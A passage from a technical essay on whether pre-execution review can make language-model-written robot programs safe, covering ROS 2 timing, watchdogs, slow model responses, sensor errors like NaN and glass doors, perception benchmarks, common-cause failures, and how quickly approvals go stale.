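The default ROS 2 executors do not follow this scheduling rule, so since 2019 researchers have developed separate analyses for them. Some cover the whole path from sensor to motor and calculate how old the data can be when the robot acts on it. Casini and colleagues report that one group used such an analysis to reconfigure the software of an autonomous racing car and reduced the longest measured delay by 19.8%. Another group used a model checker to search every possible order of events for a callback that runs too late. When the hardware and all the tasks are fixed, engineers can find many timing failures without moving the robot.

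Such analyses can still contain mistakes. Two of them calculated response times for the multithreaded executor, which can run several callbacks at once. A later group found that in certain configurations this executor can repeatedly postpone a low-priority callback because new high-priority ones keep running first. Neither earlier analysis covered this case. The group proposed a change to the executor and proved that it removes the problem.

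### Why a new program rarely qualifies

Ten of the twelve analyses of ROS 2 executors that Casini and colleagues compare take each callback's worst-case execution time as given. Nobody has measured that time for a program that a language model has just written. The program may also contain a loop with no fixed number of iterations, such as the one in which the dog approaches the ball. The research also assumes programs in C++, which suits time-critical work better than Python, but language models usually write robot programs in Python.

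A neural network's timing can be quite regular if it does about the same amount of work on every image and has the processor to itself. Delays are harder to bound when a model writes answers of varying length, the answers travel over a network, or other programs use the same processor. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) measured the response times of several models from a small computer of the kind that drones carry. An object detector running on board took 25 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. GPT-3.5, which they queried over the internet and which reasoned before answering, took 3.1 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.85. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.9.

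Engineers can calculate the probability that a robot will respond within a given time, rather than its worst-case response time. In *Testing, Verification and Improvements of Timeliness in ROS processes*, Hazim, Qu and Veres (2016) record how long each component of a robot's software takes to compute and to pass on messages. They build a model from these records and use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the probability. But the records come from trial runs of the finished system on its own hardware. Such runs are practical for a program that will plug in chargers for months, but much less so for one that someone has just requested to find a cup.

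A better option for new programs may be to control the timing of the software that runs alongside them. Linux can reserve a minimum share of processor time for chosen tasks, whatever else is running. If the controller and the primitives have reserved shares and measured execution times, the mapping program can no longer turn 0.4 seconds into 3. The generated program may still be slow, but it cannot slow down the tasks that keep the robot stable.

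### How late ROS 2 can be

Hasan and colleagues measured how often callbacks miss their deadlines under the default executors. They ran artificial workloads of two callback chains and counted a deadline as missed if a callback finished after it was due to start again.

| Executor | Utilization | Deadlines missed | Average response | Greatest lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-threaded, four threads | 0.8 | 55.2% | 0.7 ms | 7 ms |
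| Single-threaded | 0.6 | 74.8% | 118 ms | 1.76 s |

The workloads were designed to expose each executor's weaknesses and had different repetition intervals, so the two rows are not a fair comparison between executors and are weak evidence of how often a typical robot misses deadlines. But they show why the share of missed deadlines is a poor measure of danger. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels an extra 7 millimetres during a 7-millisecond delay and an extra 1.76 metres during a 1.76-second delay.

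The quick test is also unreliable for the single-threaded executor. The workload's utilization of 0.6 is below the limit of 0.69, so no task would miss a deadline if the tasks were independent and the processor always ran the most frequent one first, interrupting others where necessary. The default executor schedules tasks differently and missed three quarters of the deadlines. A reviewer who added up the processor time correctly but assumed the wrong scheduling rule would have approved this workload.

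Hasan and colleagues propose a scheduler that gives priority to the most frequent callbacks. It missed 47.6% of deadlines in its best configuration and 97.5% in its worst. The best configuration had eight threads and deadlines 10% longer than the interval between starts, so the comparison with 55.2% on four threads favors the new scheduler. Better scheduling is evidently not enough when a computer has too much to do.

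### Adding delays on purpose

*Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (Katz, Timperley and Le Goues, 2022) describes a test of how message delays affect the path of a simulated Husky, a ground robot that runs on ROS. The robot was sent along ten routes. An extra program intercepted one kind of message at a time and held each message for between 4 milliseconds and 1 second before passing it on. On every route, the robot stayed further from its waypoints on average than it did without delays. The average closest distance rose from 0.23 to 1.10 metres on one route, and from 1.16 to 1.50 metres on another.

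The most dramatic result is the hardest to interpret. When Katz and colleagues delayed the messages about the robot's own movement by 4 milliseconds, the average distance on the first route rose from 1.19 to 6.79 metres. With a delay of a full second, it was 6.80 metres. If the delay itself caused the increase, a delay 250 times as long should have made some difference. The program that added the delay may have disturbed the messages in another way, such as changing their order or losing some. The experiment is good evidence that the robot depends on how its messages arrive, but it does not show that a 4-millisecond delay is enough to send it off course.

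The researchers also prepared tests on ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot for drones and other vehicles. They inserted pauses of 2 milliseconds to 8 seconds at randomly chosen places in its code, just before functions return, but the delay results they tabulate are all for the Husky. In another of their measurements, a monitoring tool that made a simple Linux command take 186 times as long had no measurable effect on the length of a simulated ArduPilot mission, because the autopilot spends so much of its time waiting for events.

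This spare time is useful, but it can hide a fault, because a program may pass every test when the computer is lightly loaded and then fail when another task uses that time. Reviewers can look for such faults by inserting delays into the simulation. If they make the detector in the example take 3 seconds, the simulated dog walks 3 metres and the fault is obvious. The simulator has to keep running while the program waits, because pausing it during each call would hide the delay. This method can reveal programs that cannot tolerate a delay, but not when a delay will occur.

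### Watchdogs and commands that expire

The simplest protection during the run is to let every movement command expire. If the dog's base starts braking half a second after the last command, the dog travels only half a metre plus its braking distance while waiting for a detector that takes 3 seconds. This works even if nobody knows why the detector was slow or how slow it might become.

The expiry time has to suit the program. With the 200 milliseconds that AgiBot's controller allows, the dog in the example would start to brake halfway through a normal detector call. A developer might then add a second thread that repeats the last velocity command every 100 milliseconds. The dog would walk smoothly again, but it would no longer stop if the detector hung, because the second thread would keep sending new "forward" commands.

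A watchdog timer is the more general form of this protection. It counts down and stops the robot if it reaches zero, so the program has to reset it regularly. The reset should come from the part of the program that makes decisions, which in the example is the part waiting for the detector. A separate thread could keep resetting the timer even after that part had stalled.

The watchdog also needs to run independently of the detector. If it is a timer callback in the same single-threaded executor, it cannot run until the detector has finished. Switching to several threads does not solve this by itself because, as Casini and colleagues explain, ROS 2 by default puts all of a component's callbacks into one group and never runs two from the same group at once. The developer has to put the watchdog in a different group or, better, on a separate processor in the robot's base. Before the robot moves,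 a reviewer can check where the watchdog runs.

A watchdog has to react when an expected signal doesn't arrive, whereas the monitor that Hasan and colleagues built records a missed deadline only when the task finishes. That is enough for an experiment, but on the dog it would report the problem after the dog had travelled 3 metres, and it would report nothing if the detector never returned.

Expiry gives less protection against old messages. Suppose a "forward" command waits in a queue for 2 seconds before reaching the base. If the base counts half a second from the command's arrival, the dog walks for another half second on a command that should already have expired. The base should count from when the program sent the command, which requires the two computers' clocks to agree. ROS 2 offers a filter that discards any message older than the previous one, but thirty old images in the right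 order would all pass. A queue that holds only the newest image avoids the backlog, though it can lengthen the total delay in some setups.

A guard that monitors the distance to obstacles would stop the robot dog in front of a table even if the program had frozen, as long as the guard's own checks run on time. With no obstacle nearby, the dog would keep walking. A watchdog would stop it in that case too, because it triggers when the program stops sending signals. Both safeguards work only if stopping is safe, which isn't true for a drone in flight because it falls when its motors stop.

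### Waiting for a slow answer

Sinha and colleagues designed a system called AESOP for a robot that must keep moving while it waits for a language model's response. Their example is a delivery drone that finds an unexpected object on its landing site. A language model can assess whether the object matters and where else to land, but by the time the response arrives, the drone may have flown too far or too low to reach the alternative site.

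AESOP therefore divides the work between a fast and a slow model. The fast model converts a description of the camera image into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier uneventful flights. Together with object detection, this takes about 50 milliseconds. If the scene looks unusual, the slow model decides whether to continue or choose one of several recovery regions, such as a field or a holding area in the air.

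In the meantime the drone follows a special kind of plan. The controller calculates a path to each available recovery region and requires all of them to begin with the same commands. If K is the longest time the slow model may take, and *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the command that recovery plan *i* gives at time *t*, the requirement is:

> For all recovery plans i and j, and every t up to K: uᵢ(t) = uⱼ(t)

The drone can follow this common beginning before the answer arrives and still reach the chosen region afterward. It usually slows down, because slower flight keeps more regions reachable. If the model classifies the object as harmless, the drone speeds up again and lands as planned.

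Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights with a model that could take up to 1.5 seconds to answer. A controller that waited for the model's answer before planning a recovery reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. One that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the model's delay reached it in 23%, and AESOP reached it in 100%. Having a fallback ready is therefore of little use if it expires before the model answers. AESOP's 100% follows from its design, as long as the answer arrives within K and the drone flies as the controller predicts.

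Success here means reaching the region the model chose, whether or not the choice was good. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A current model would probably judge better but might not answer sooner. The models Berman and colleagues tested this year still needed several seconds for each command.

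The guarantee also depends on K, which nobody can calculate for a model on someone else's server. For flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds, a limit that 95% of the answers met. No answer exceeded it during the flights. The proof does not cover slower answers, and they leave what the drone should do in that case to future work. A default region would be a reasonable choice, since every plan is still possible when K runs out. GPT-4, which averaged 18.9 seconds, would have been too slow because the controller planned only 10 seconds ahead.

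*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that uses large, slow models during normal operation to anticipate what could go wrong and identify places to retreat to. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a path to one of these places that avoids areas the system considers unsafe. In tests on synthetic data and on recordings from a walking robot, this approach classified hazards more accurately than querying a slow model on the spot. The robot doesn't have to wait for an answer in an emergency, but it relies on earlier reasoning about a scene that may have changed.

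## Can review find failures that depend on what the sensors report?

A program can act on a false sensor report even when all its commands arrive on time. The lines below run in a loop, moving the robot dog forward in short steps and stopping it in front of an obstacle.

```python
r = read_range()    # metres to the nearest obstacle ahead
if r < 0.5:
    stop()
else:
    set_velocity(0.5, 0.0, 0.0, 0.2)
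```

A reviewer can check both branches. If `r` is below half a metre, the dog stops. Otherwise it walks for 0.2 seconds, which takes it 10 centimetres further, and measures again. A solver can confirm this for every number the sensor might return, so review can prove:

> For every r: if r < 0.5, then the dog stops.

But the people near the dog need a guarantee about the true distance *d*:

> For every d: if d < 0.5, then the dog stops.

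Inferring one statement from the other requires an assumption about the sensor, such as that *r* never exceeds *d* by more than 10 centimetres. The program can then stop at a reading of 0.6 instead of 0.5. A reviewer can check that the program leaves this margin, but whether the assumption holds depends on the sensor and on what is in the room.

### Missing and misleading readings

When a range sensor fails to get a measurement, its software often returns NaN ("not a number"). Python treats the comparison `r < 0.5` as false when `r` is NaN, so the dog keeps walking for as long as the measurements fail.

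Swapping the branches fixes this. If the program walks only when `r >= 0.5` and stops otherwise, the dog stops when `r` is NaN. The two versions behave identically for every ordinary number, so a reviewer who thinks only of distances, or a solver that treats `r` as a real number, would find them equivalent. Z3 can also model floating-point numbers, including NaN, and would then find the fault.

A laser scanner makes the problem harder to spot, because it returns hundreds of distances and the program usually takes the smallest. In Python, `min([nan, 0.3])` is NaN, but `min([0.3, nan])` is 0.3, so a failed first measurement can hide an obstacle 30 centimetres away, while a failure later in the list does no harm. Tests could easily miss this, but a static check could flag every `min` over unfiltered sensor readings.

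A reviewer can also require an explicit validity check, such as stopping whenever `r` is not a finite number. The table compares the original program with a version that has this check.

| What is ahead | Reading | Original program | With the validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box at 0.4 m | 0.4 | Stops | Stops |
| A box at 0.4 m, but the measurement fails | NaN | Walks on | Stops |
| Nothing within the sensor's range | Infinity | Walks on | Stops needlessly |
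| A glass door at 0.4 m, with a wall behind it at 3 m | 3.0 | Walks on | Walks on |

The needless stop is easy to correct if the interface document explains that infinity means "nothing in range", which is the convention in ROS. The glass door is harder to correct because most of a laser's light passes through glass, so the sensor may measure the wall behind the door. Three metres is an ordinary reading, so no check on the value alone can reject it.

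Comparing successive readings doesn't help either, because as the dog walks, the distance to the wall shrinks by 10 centimetres every 0.2 seconds, just as it would if the way were clear. A larger margin would have to cover an error of 2.6 metres, so the dog would stop whenever it measured less than 3.1 metres and could hardly move in an ordinary room.

### Programs with perfect perception

The benchmark in *CaP-X* can be used to compare robot programs with and without perception errors. It covers 12 language models and seven simulated tasks for robot arms: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each tier of the benchmark gives the model's program a particular combination of information and functions to use, and each task has 100 trials per tier. In four of the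 tiers, the model writes one program and cannot revise it.

| Tier | Information about objects | Functions | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact, from the simulator | High-level, such as "get the object's position" | No |
| S2 | From perception software | The same high-level functions | No |
| S3 | From perception software | Low-level, such as "find the pixels that match this text" | Yes |
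| S4 | From perception software | The same low-level functions | No |

The important comparison is between S1 and S2. In S1, the function that returns a cube's position reads it from the simulator, while in S2 the same function finds the cube in a camera image and calculates its position from a depth image, which records the distance to each point. The average success rate is highest in S1, lower in S2 and lowest in S4, where the best models succeed in just over 30% of trials.

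The benchmark also records how many programs run without crashing. This rate drops in the low-level tiers and, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, collapses for the weaker models. But crashes explain only part of the fall in success. They should explain little of the difference between S1 and S2, since the programs call the same functions in both. A reviewer who saw only the code could not tell which of the two tiers a program came from.

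The comparison measures how much perception lowers performance overall, but not which errors are responsible. When the simulator supplies the exact state, *CaP-X* runs only the software that calculates arm movements, without the neural network that proposes grasps from depth images. The gap therefore includes the effects of bad grasps as well as misjudged positions. The models also write new programs for each tier, so the comparison is between averages rather than between runs of the same program under both conditions. Because the simulator draws the camera images, the errors in S2 come from misinterpreting clean images, without the glare, dirt and blind spots that a real camera adds.

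Programs written by people give a better idea of how one fixed program performs across repeated trials. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote programs for the same tasks and debugged them until they worked reliably. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. With real perception software, the program for stacking cubes succeeded in 73 out of 100 trials. The same program failed in the other 27, so any single verdict based on its text would have been wrong for some trials. Some of these failures probably happened because cubes slipped, not because of perception errors.

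*CaP-X* also contains evidence in favour of review. The researchers trained a small model by rewarding it for successful programs, using exact object positions because perception errors can make "otherwise correct programs" fail. When they tested the model with real perception software, training had raised its success rate from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube, from 4% to 44% at stacking and from 30% to 93% at wiping. On a real arm, stacking improved from 3 successes in 25 trials to 19. The untrained model often moved the gripper straight to the target and opened it without having picked anything up, a fault that a reviewer can find in seconds. For a weak model, then, bad code can cause far more failures than bad perception.

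### Wrong answers in the right format

A perception function usually returns its mistakes in the same format as its correct answers. In a harder set of tasks, the researchers asked an agent to put a can of alphabet soup into a basket. The software that finds objects in images often returned the can of tomato sauce instead. The agent succeeded in 2% of trials when the objects had swapped places and in 4% when the instruction had changed. Awkward grasps that knocked over other cans also contributed to the failures. The wrong can comes with an outline and a confidence score, as the right one would, so a program that only checks whether the search found something will continue with the wrong can.

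A program can reject some wrong results because they are clearly implausible. In one run of the restacking task, the grasp planner returned a grasp for the red cube about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, although another function had located the cube 70 centimetres away. The first program didn't check for this, but after the failure the model added a check that rejects any grasp within 20 centimetres of the base. A reviewer could have asked for this check in advance, or for a better one that compares the two positions and so could also catch a wrong grasp 40 centimetres from the base.

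Errors spread further if a program stores what it has perceived. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) describes robot programs that keep a running record of the robot and its surroundings and base their decisions on it. The system's only visual input is colour images, and a recognition error can put a wrong value into the record. Any later instruction that reads that value may then have the wrong effect, even if the instruction itself is correct.

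### A green ball on green grass

In Project Fetch, the organisers arbitrarily assigned a green beach ball to the team with Claude, and the team trained a detector to recognise green balls. Anthropic reports that the detector worked well in testing but that the robot was at first "flummoxed" when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

A reviewer with only the program's text would probably have missed this fault, because the text doesn't include the colour of the floor. But the teams already knew about the patch of grass, since they had to bring the ball back to it in the first part of the experiment. Anyone who knew the task could have asked what colour the grass was and tested the detector on a few photographs of the ball lying there. Anthropic attributes the problem to the people, who specified the objective as a green ball when a less specific description might have worked better.

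The consequences depend on how the rest of the program handles a failed detection. In the ball-fetching program described earlier, if the detector finds nothing, the loop ends and the dog stands still. If it mistakes the grass for the ball, the dog walks towards the grass. A reviewer can compare these outcomes without knowing which will happen, and ask for a program in which both are harmless.

### A doorway that was a wall

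Claude Fable 5's collision in Project Pilot began with an error in a map. Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to know whether a model could write the software for a drone that finds a particular person in an office and follows them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and built a simulated test of each, called Drone-Bench:

- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a three-dimensional model and a flat map of obstacles.
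- Localize: work out from the drone's current camera view where it is on the map.
- Navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting the position along the way.
- Detect: find the person in the camera images with the help of a reference photo.
- Follow: keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance.

Andon Labs' staff, who are not full-time roboticists, wrote a reference solution to each part with the help of coding agents. They tested 15 models from three developers, and Fable 5 did best. Its best runs beat the reference solution on every part except reconstruction, where the models reached only about 47% of the reference score. Fable 5's average over ten runs beat the reference on three of the five parts.

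On the real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the reference solution, but errors in its map kept it from flying from one room to another.

The simulated tests gave some warning before the flight, because they had already shown that reconstruction was the weak part. That is a good reason to test perception separately from the program that uses it. Someone could also have compared the finished map with the real office, a form of pre-execution review that would probably have exposed the false doorway. This check works for one office, which is all that Project Pilot tested, but it works less well for a robot that has to map an unfamiliar building as it goes.

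Small errors matter too. In one submission, Fable 5 estimated the tilt of the simulated drone's camera from the lines between the floor tiles and came within four degrees of the true value. A four-degree error shifts the estimated position of a point five metres away by about 35 centimetres, which could be enough to misplace a door frame.

### Adding sensor errors to a simulation

Supporters of review can answer that a simulator can also give a program faulty readings, by deleting objects, shifting distances or returning NaN. These tests can reveal many programs that rely too heavily on their sensors.

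*PRISM* (2026) tests a household-task planner running on GPT-5.2 with accurate and faulty information about the visible objects. With a correct list of these objects, the planner succeeded in 74% of runs on 45 tasks. When the simulator randomly removed 20% of the objects from the list, success fell only to 72%. With 40% removed, it fell to 64%, mostly because of long tasks in which an object missed early caused trouble later. The planner did worse still when a vision-language model had to recognise object types from the camera image, even though the simulator then supplied the objects' exact identities. *PRISM* attributes this to systematic errors, in which the model repeatedly gets the same thing wrong.

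Repeated observations explain why random errors do less damage. If each look misses an object with a probability of 40%, and the looks are independent, five looks in a row all miss it with a probability of:

> 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

If the model systematically mistakes a kettle for a vase, looking again won't correct the error. *PhysCaP* (2026), which lets a robot explore objects by handling them, reports a similar limit. The robot repeats each measurement to reduce mechanical noise. But if the program's description fits several objects, as happened with look-alikes in a task involving avocados, the robot may measure the wrong one. Repeating the measurement then only gives a more precise result for the wrong object.

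Simulated runs can nevertheless reveal systematic errors if the simulation contains them. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model uses images and records from a simulated attempt to rewrite the robot's program. The first program for lifting a cube never got past reaching for it. The model found a 2.5-centimetre depth error in the vision code and added a correction. The second attempt failed because the gripper pressed down while closing. The third succeeded, as did four further runs with the cube in random positions.

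In the same work, a stacking task exposed errors of 5 to 8 centimetres in the vision code. Lifting a cube had not exposed them because it requires less precision than stacking, which allows an error of only 2 centimetres. A perception function that works for one task may therefore be too inaccurate for the next, so a reviewer has to compare its accuracy with what the new task requires.

However, the corrections fit the simulator. In another task, the program looked for a silver can and found nothing, because the can appears red in the simulated camera image. The robot could find the can once the program searched for red instead. On a real robot, that correction helps only if the real can is red.

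In a broader measurement by Chen and colleagues, perception caused 11% of program failures before the models had any feedback from simulated runs, and 7% after two rounds of feedback and revision. The share caused by program bugs fell from 3% to zero, while the share caused by misplaced objects rose from 31% to 39% because the improved programs got further before failing. In the wrench task, perception caused 70% of the failures of DeepSeek V4's first programs. The model corrected those errors after feedback, and in every remaining failure the motion planner could not find a path. Feedback from simulated runs can evidently remove many perception errors, but some failures appear only after earlier ones are fixed.

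A glass door is harder to test in simulation, since many simulators let a range sensor register glass like any other surface. Somebody who thinks of this problem can easily add a door that the sensor cannot detect. But if the dog has only a laser sensor, every version of the program that still lets it move through ordinary rooms will fail the test. The simulation would then show that the robot needs another sensor.

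### When the guard reads the same sensor

A runtime guard that measures the distance to obstacles with the same laser would not stop the dog either. It would read 3 metres, compare this with the 0.65 metres the dog needs to brake from full speed, and let the program continue. The proof for the guard remains valid, but its premise about the sensor's accuracy is false. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two protections that were supposed to back each other up.

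Common causes can ruin a calculation that looks very reassuring. Suppose that each of two sensors misses an obstacle once in a thousand encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in a million. Now let β be the share of each sensor's misses that come from a cause affecting both. A standard approximation in reliability engineering is:

> P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If *p* is one in a thousand and β is 10%, the probability that both sensors fail together is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. For two identical lasers in a building full of glass, β may be close to 100%, in which case the second laser adds almost no protection.

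The remedy is to give the guard a sensor that fails for different reasons than the program's sensor does. An ultrasonic sensor, which measures the echo of a sound pulse, usually detects glass, though it can miss soft or steeply angled surfaces. In Project Pilot, a guard with its own range sensor could have stopped the drone, but one that relied on Fable 5's map would have had the same doorway in its data.

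*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) reports two examples of independent sensing. In a shape-sorting task, the agent mistook a rectangular opening for the square one and kept pushing a cube against it with increasing force until the robot arm triggered a protective stop. In another run, the detector for a white ring returned a yellow one, and the arm pressed a rod into the table until it triggered the same kind of stop. Both stops were responses to force on the arm, which did not depend on how the camera images were interpreted.

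These stops came only after contact. That is acceptable for a slow arm pushing on a toy, but not for a drone or a heavy robot near people. The stops also did not prevent errors that involve no unusual force. In a third run, the agent viewed two rings at an angle, judged the pink one to be larger than the white one, and built the tower in the wrong order. The agent recovered from a false assumption in 10 of its 30 successful trials, but in four other runs it kept a false assumption and failed.

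Stepwise checking has the same weakness if its new facts come from the original sensor. VeBot drives to the edge of the known map when it lacks information, but the laser has already measured the space behind a glass door and recorded it as free. The verifier would not treat that space as unknown, so it would not wait. Stricter instructions may not help either. In *CaP-X*, an agent that could look at the scene again after each attempt sometimes wrongly concluded that it had finished. The researchers told it to demand explicit evidence for every step and to treat missing evidence as failure, but they gave it no new source of evidence. Average success over the seven tasks fell from 68.3% to 65.4%.

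Review can find many shared causes of failure before the robot moves. A reviewer can trace the program's decision and the guard's decision back to the sensors that supply them. If both depend on the same laser, map or object detector, the program and the guard share a fault that testing on ordinary walls will not reveal. The reviewer should also check the wiring, because two different sensors on one power supply can lose power together.

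## How long does an approval stay valid when the surroundings change?

Accurate sensors measure the surroundings at one moment, but an approval may have to stay valid for much longer. Suppose a reviewer measures six clear metres in front of the robot dog and correctly approves a command to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. Then someone puts a table four metres ahead of the dog. The program hasn't changed and the reviewer made no mistake, but the approval is now stale because it no longer holds when the dog acts.

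### Before the start and during the run

Whether review can catch the table depends on when the table arrives. If someone puts it there overnight, between the review and the start, a second measurement just before the dog sets off will find it. The reviewer can approve the program only on condition that the first six metres are clear at the start, which a few lines of code can test. This test is still pre-execution review, since it ends before the robot moves, and it shortens the gap between review and movement from a night to a fraction of a second.

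If someone carries the table into the room two seconds after the dog has set off, no check before the start could have detected it. Review can only limit the damage in advance, for instance by approving half a metre of movement at a time. Checking before each step leaves the same gap on a smaller scale. VeBot, for example, rejects a target blocked by a chair only if the chair is already there when it checks.

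Programmers call the interval between a check and the action that relies on it the gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic example, a program checks whether a user may change a file, somebody replaces the file, and the program then opens the replacement. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the same problem in software agents that run on language models. An agent might read a calendar and act on it in a later step, assuming that nothing has changed. Security researchers worry about attackers who make such changes on purpose, but a robot can have this problem without an attacker, because people move around, doors close, and the robot's own movement changes its distance from the objects around it.

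### Verdicts eight steps later

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals become stale with no attacker involved. The study used five simulated self-adaptive systems (programs that keep adjusting their own settings as conditions change), none of which is a robot.

In each system, a controller proposes an action and a fixed rule determines whether the action is acceptable in the current state. For the sensor network DeltaIoT, for example, the rule requires that the network lose at most 10% of its data packets. The researchers recorded complete runs, then checked each proposed action, unchanged, by the same rule against the state recorded some steps later.

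After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of the actions in one system and 48.4% in another. These figures include both actions that had become acceptable and actions that no longer were. Only the second kind is dangerous, so the researchers also counted how many approvals that were correct when given were no longer valid after eight steps, with and without a freshness check that rejects approvals likely to be out of date.

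| System | What it adjusts | Expired without the check | Expired with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Radio links in a sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairs to an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | Choice of object-detection model | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex | Assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

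In this main test, the fixed rule also gave the approvals, instead of a language model. This was sensible because every approval was then correct at first, so any later failure was due to the delay. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often a robot's approvals would expire, especially because the length of a step varies between systems.

In DeltaIoT and SimTune, about 48% of verdicts had changed after a single step, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were an independent coin toss, and the share barely rose after that. A faster approver would hardly help in such a system, because a verdict even one step old is nearly useless. In mRUBiS the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a shorter delay would help. Verdicts that depend on a robot's distance from a wall probably change more like those in mRUBiS, because the distance changes gradually, but a person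 stepping out of a doorway can reverse a verdict within one step.

Shraga and colleagues also had four language models judge actions in DeltaIoT. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later. Some had been unacceptable from the start, so the figures include misjudged actions as well as approvals that went out of date. The models were small. A stronger model would misjudge fewer actions, but the network would still change while it reasoned. The researchers have not yet tested the freshness check on approvals from a language model.

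### Estimating how long an approval lasts

The freshness check estimates an approval's lifetime from two numbers:

> lifetime in steps = distance to the safety limit / recent change per step

Suppose a robot's controller issues one command per step, each step takes 0.25 seconds, and an approval takes 2 seconds, or 8 steps, to arrive. The robot has 1.2 metres to spare before it would be too close to an obstacle, and this margin has been shrinking by 0.15 metres a step. The approval lasts 1.2/0.15 = 8 steps, so it arrives barely in time for the robot to use it. If the margin shrinks by 0.2 metres a step, the approval lasts only 6 steps. It then expires before it arrives, and the robot has to use its fallback.

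The age counts from when the sensor took its reading, not from when the model answered. If the camera image was already half a second old when the model received it, that delay uses up two of the steps.

A check that rejected every approval would never let an expired one through, so the zeros in the table could reflect excessive caution. Shraga and colleagues tested this in DeltaIoT by comparing the system's average reward, a score for how well it did its job. The score was −960 with or without the freshness check. It fell to −1,050 when the check considered only the distance to the limit, and to −1,200 when it rejected everything above a fixed age. A check that considered only the rate of change was useless there, since 23.9% of its approvals still expired. The check therefore seems to need both the distance and the rate of change, though this comparison covered only one of the five systems.

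One proposal is that every approval should come with a record of the situation and action it covers, the time of the observation, an expiry rule, and a fallback. The fallback needs as much thought as the expiry rule. Repeating the last command is not inherently safe, and it would be the worst choice for a robot dog walking towards a table. Standing still is usually better.

### A person who suddenly starts walking

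The rule relies on the near future resembling the recent past. It calculates recent change as a running average, in which the latest step counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. This keeps one noisy reading from causing a needless stop, but it also makes the average slow to respond to a real change.

In the first example, the margin was 1.2 metres and shrank by 0.15 metres a step. If a person ahead starts walking towards the robot and the margin shrinks by 0.4 metres a step instead, it will be gone after three steps, although the approval is supposed to last eight. Recalculating after one step helps only a little. The average has risen to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.175 metres, and 0.8 metres of the margin are left, so the rule allows four more steps when the margin will last only two.

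An empty corridor is an even harder case. Because nothing has moved, the recent change is close to zero, and the approval's estimated lifetime would be almost unlimited if the rule did not include a maximum. Yet someone could open a door before the approval expires. For this reason, Shraga and colleagues call their check a heuristic and claim no guarantee for it.

The rule becomes a guarantee if it uses the largest change possible in one step instead of the recent change. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and people move at up to 1.6 metres per second. The distance between them can then shrink by 2.6 metres per second, or 0.65 metres a step, so a margin of 1.2 metres lasts for one step. The robot would need a margin of 5.2 metres to use an approval that takes 2 seconds. A language model that takes 2 seconds to answer is therefore of little use as the last check before a robot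 moves among people, however good its judgement is.

A faster checker needs much less room. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only while designing the system, to turn the text of a safety standard into a rule about distance and delay. At run time, a small neural network detects people and ordinary code applies the rule. The software keeps only the newest camera image. In tests, the system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to get from image to safety signal, and never more than 58. Something moving at 2.6 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in 58 milliseconds.

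### What a guard must add for people

The guard described earlier sends the robot dog a brake command when an obstacle is 0.65 metres away. That distance is enough for the dog to stop before hitting a table, but a person can keep walking towards the dog while it brakes.

The dog takes 0.8 seconds to stop, made up of 0.1 seconds until the next check, 0.2 seconds of reaction delay and 0.5 seconds of braking. Someone who approaches at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.28 metres in that time, so the guard must order braking at:

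> 0.65 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.93 m

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use the same sum to set the protective field around industrial robots, the area in which a person's presence triggers a stop. In their formula, *v* is the robot's speed, *v*ₕ the person's speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate, and C an allowance for sensor error and for body parts that enter the field before the sensor detects them:

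> R ≥ vt + vₕ(t + v/a) + v²/2a + C

Only the second term depends on the person, and for the dog it is about twice the sum of the others. Slowing the dog down reduces this term only partly, because the person keeps walking at full speed during the dog's reaction time. At 0.3 metres per second, the dog needs about 21 centimetres for a table and 93 for a person.

*AnyUser* (2026) describes a household robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and keeps 0.30 metres from obstacles. The calculation behind that distance includes the robot's speed, braking, delay and sensor error, but not people's movement, which is easy to leave out. The robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop, during which a person can walk 0.96 metres. The margin is enough for furniture. Near people, it is safe only if they stop or if a collision with such a slow robot is harmless. Both are plausible in a home, but the calculation does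 not establish either.

A simple range sensor also can't distinguish a table from a person, so the guard has to stop the dog 1.93 metres from every table. A guard that recognises people can use the shorter distance for tables, but its safety then depends on recognising people correctly.

### Speed and separation monitoring

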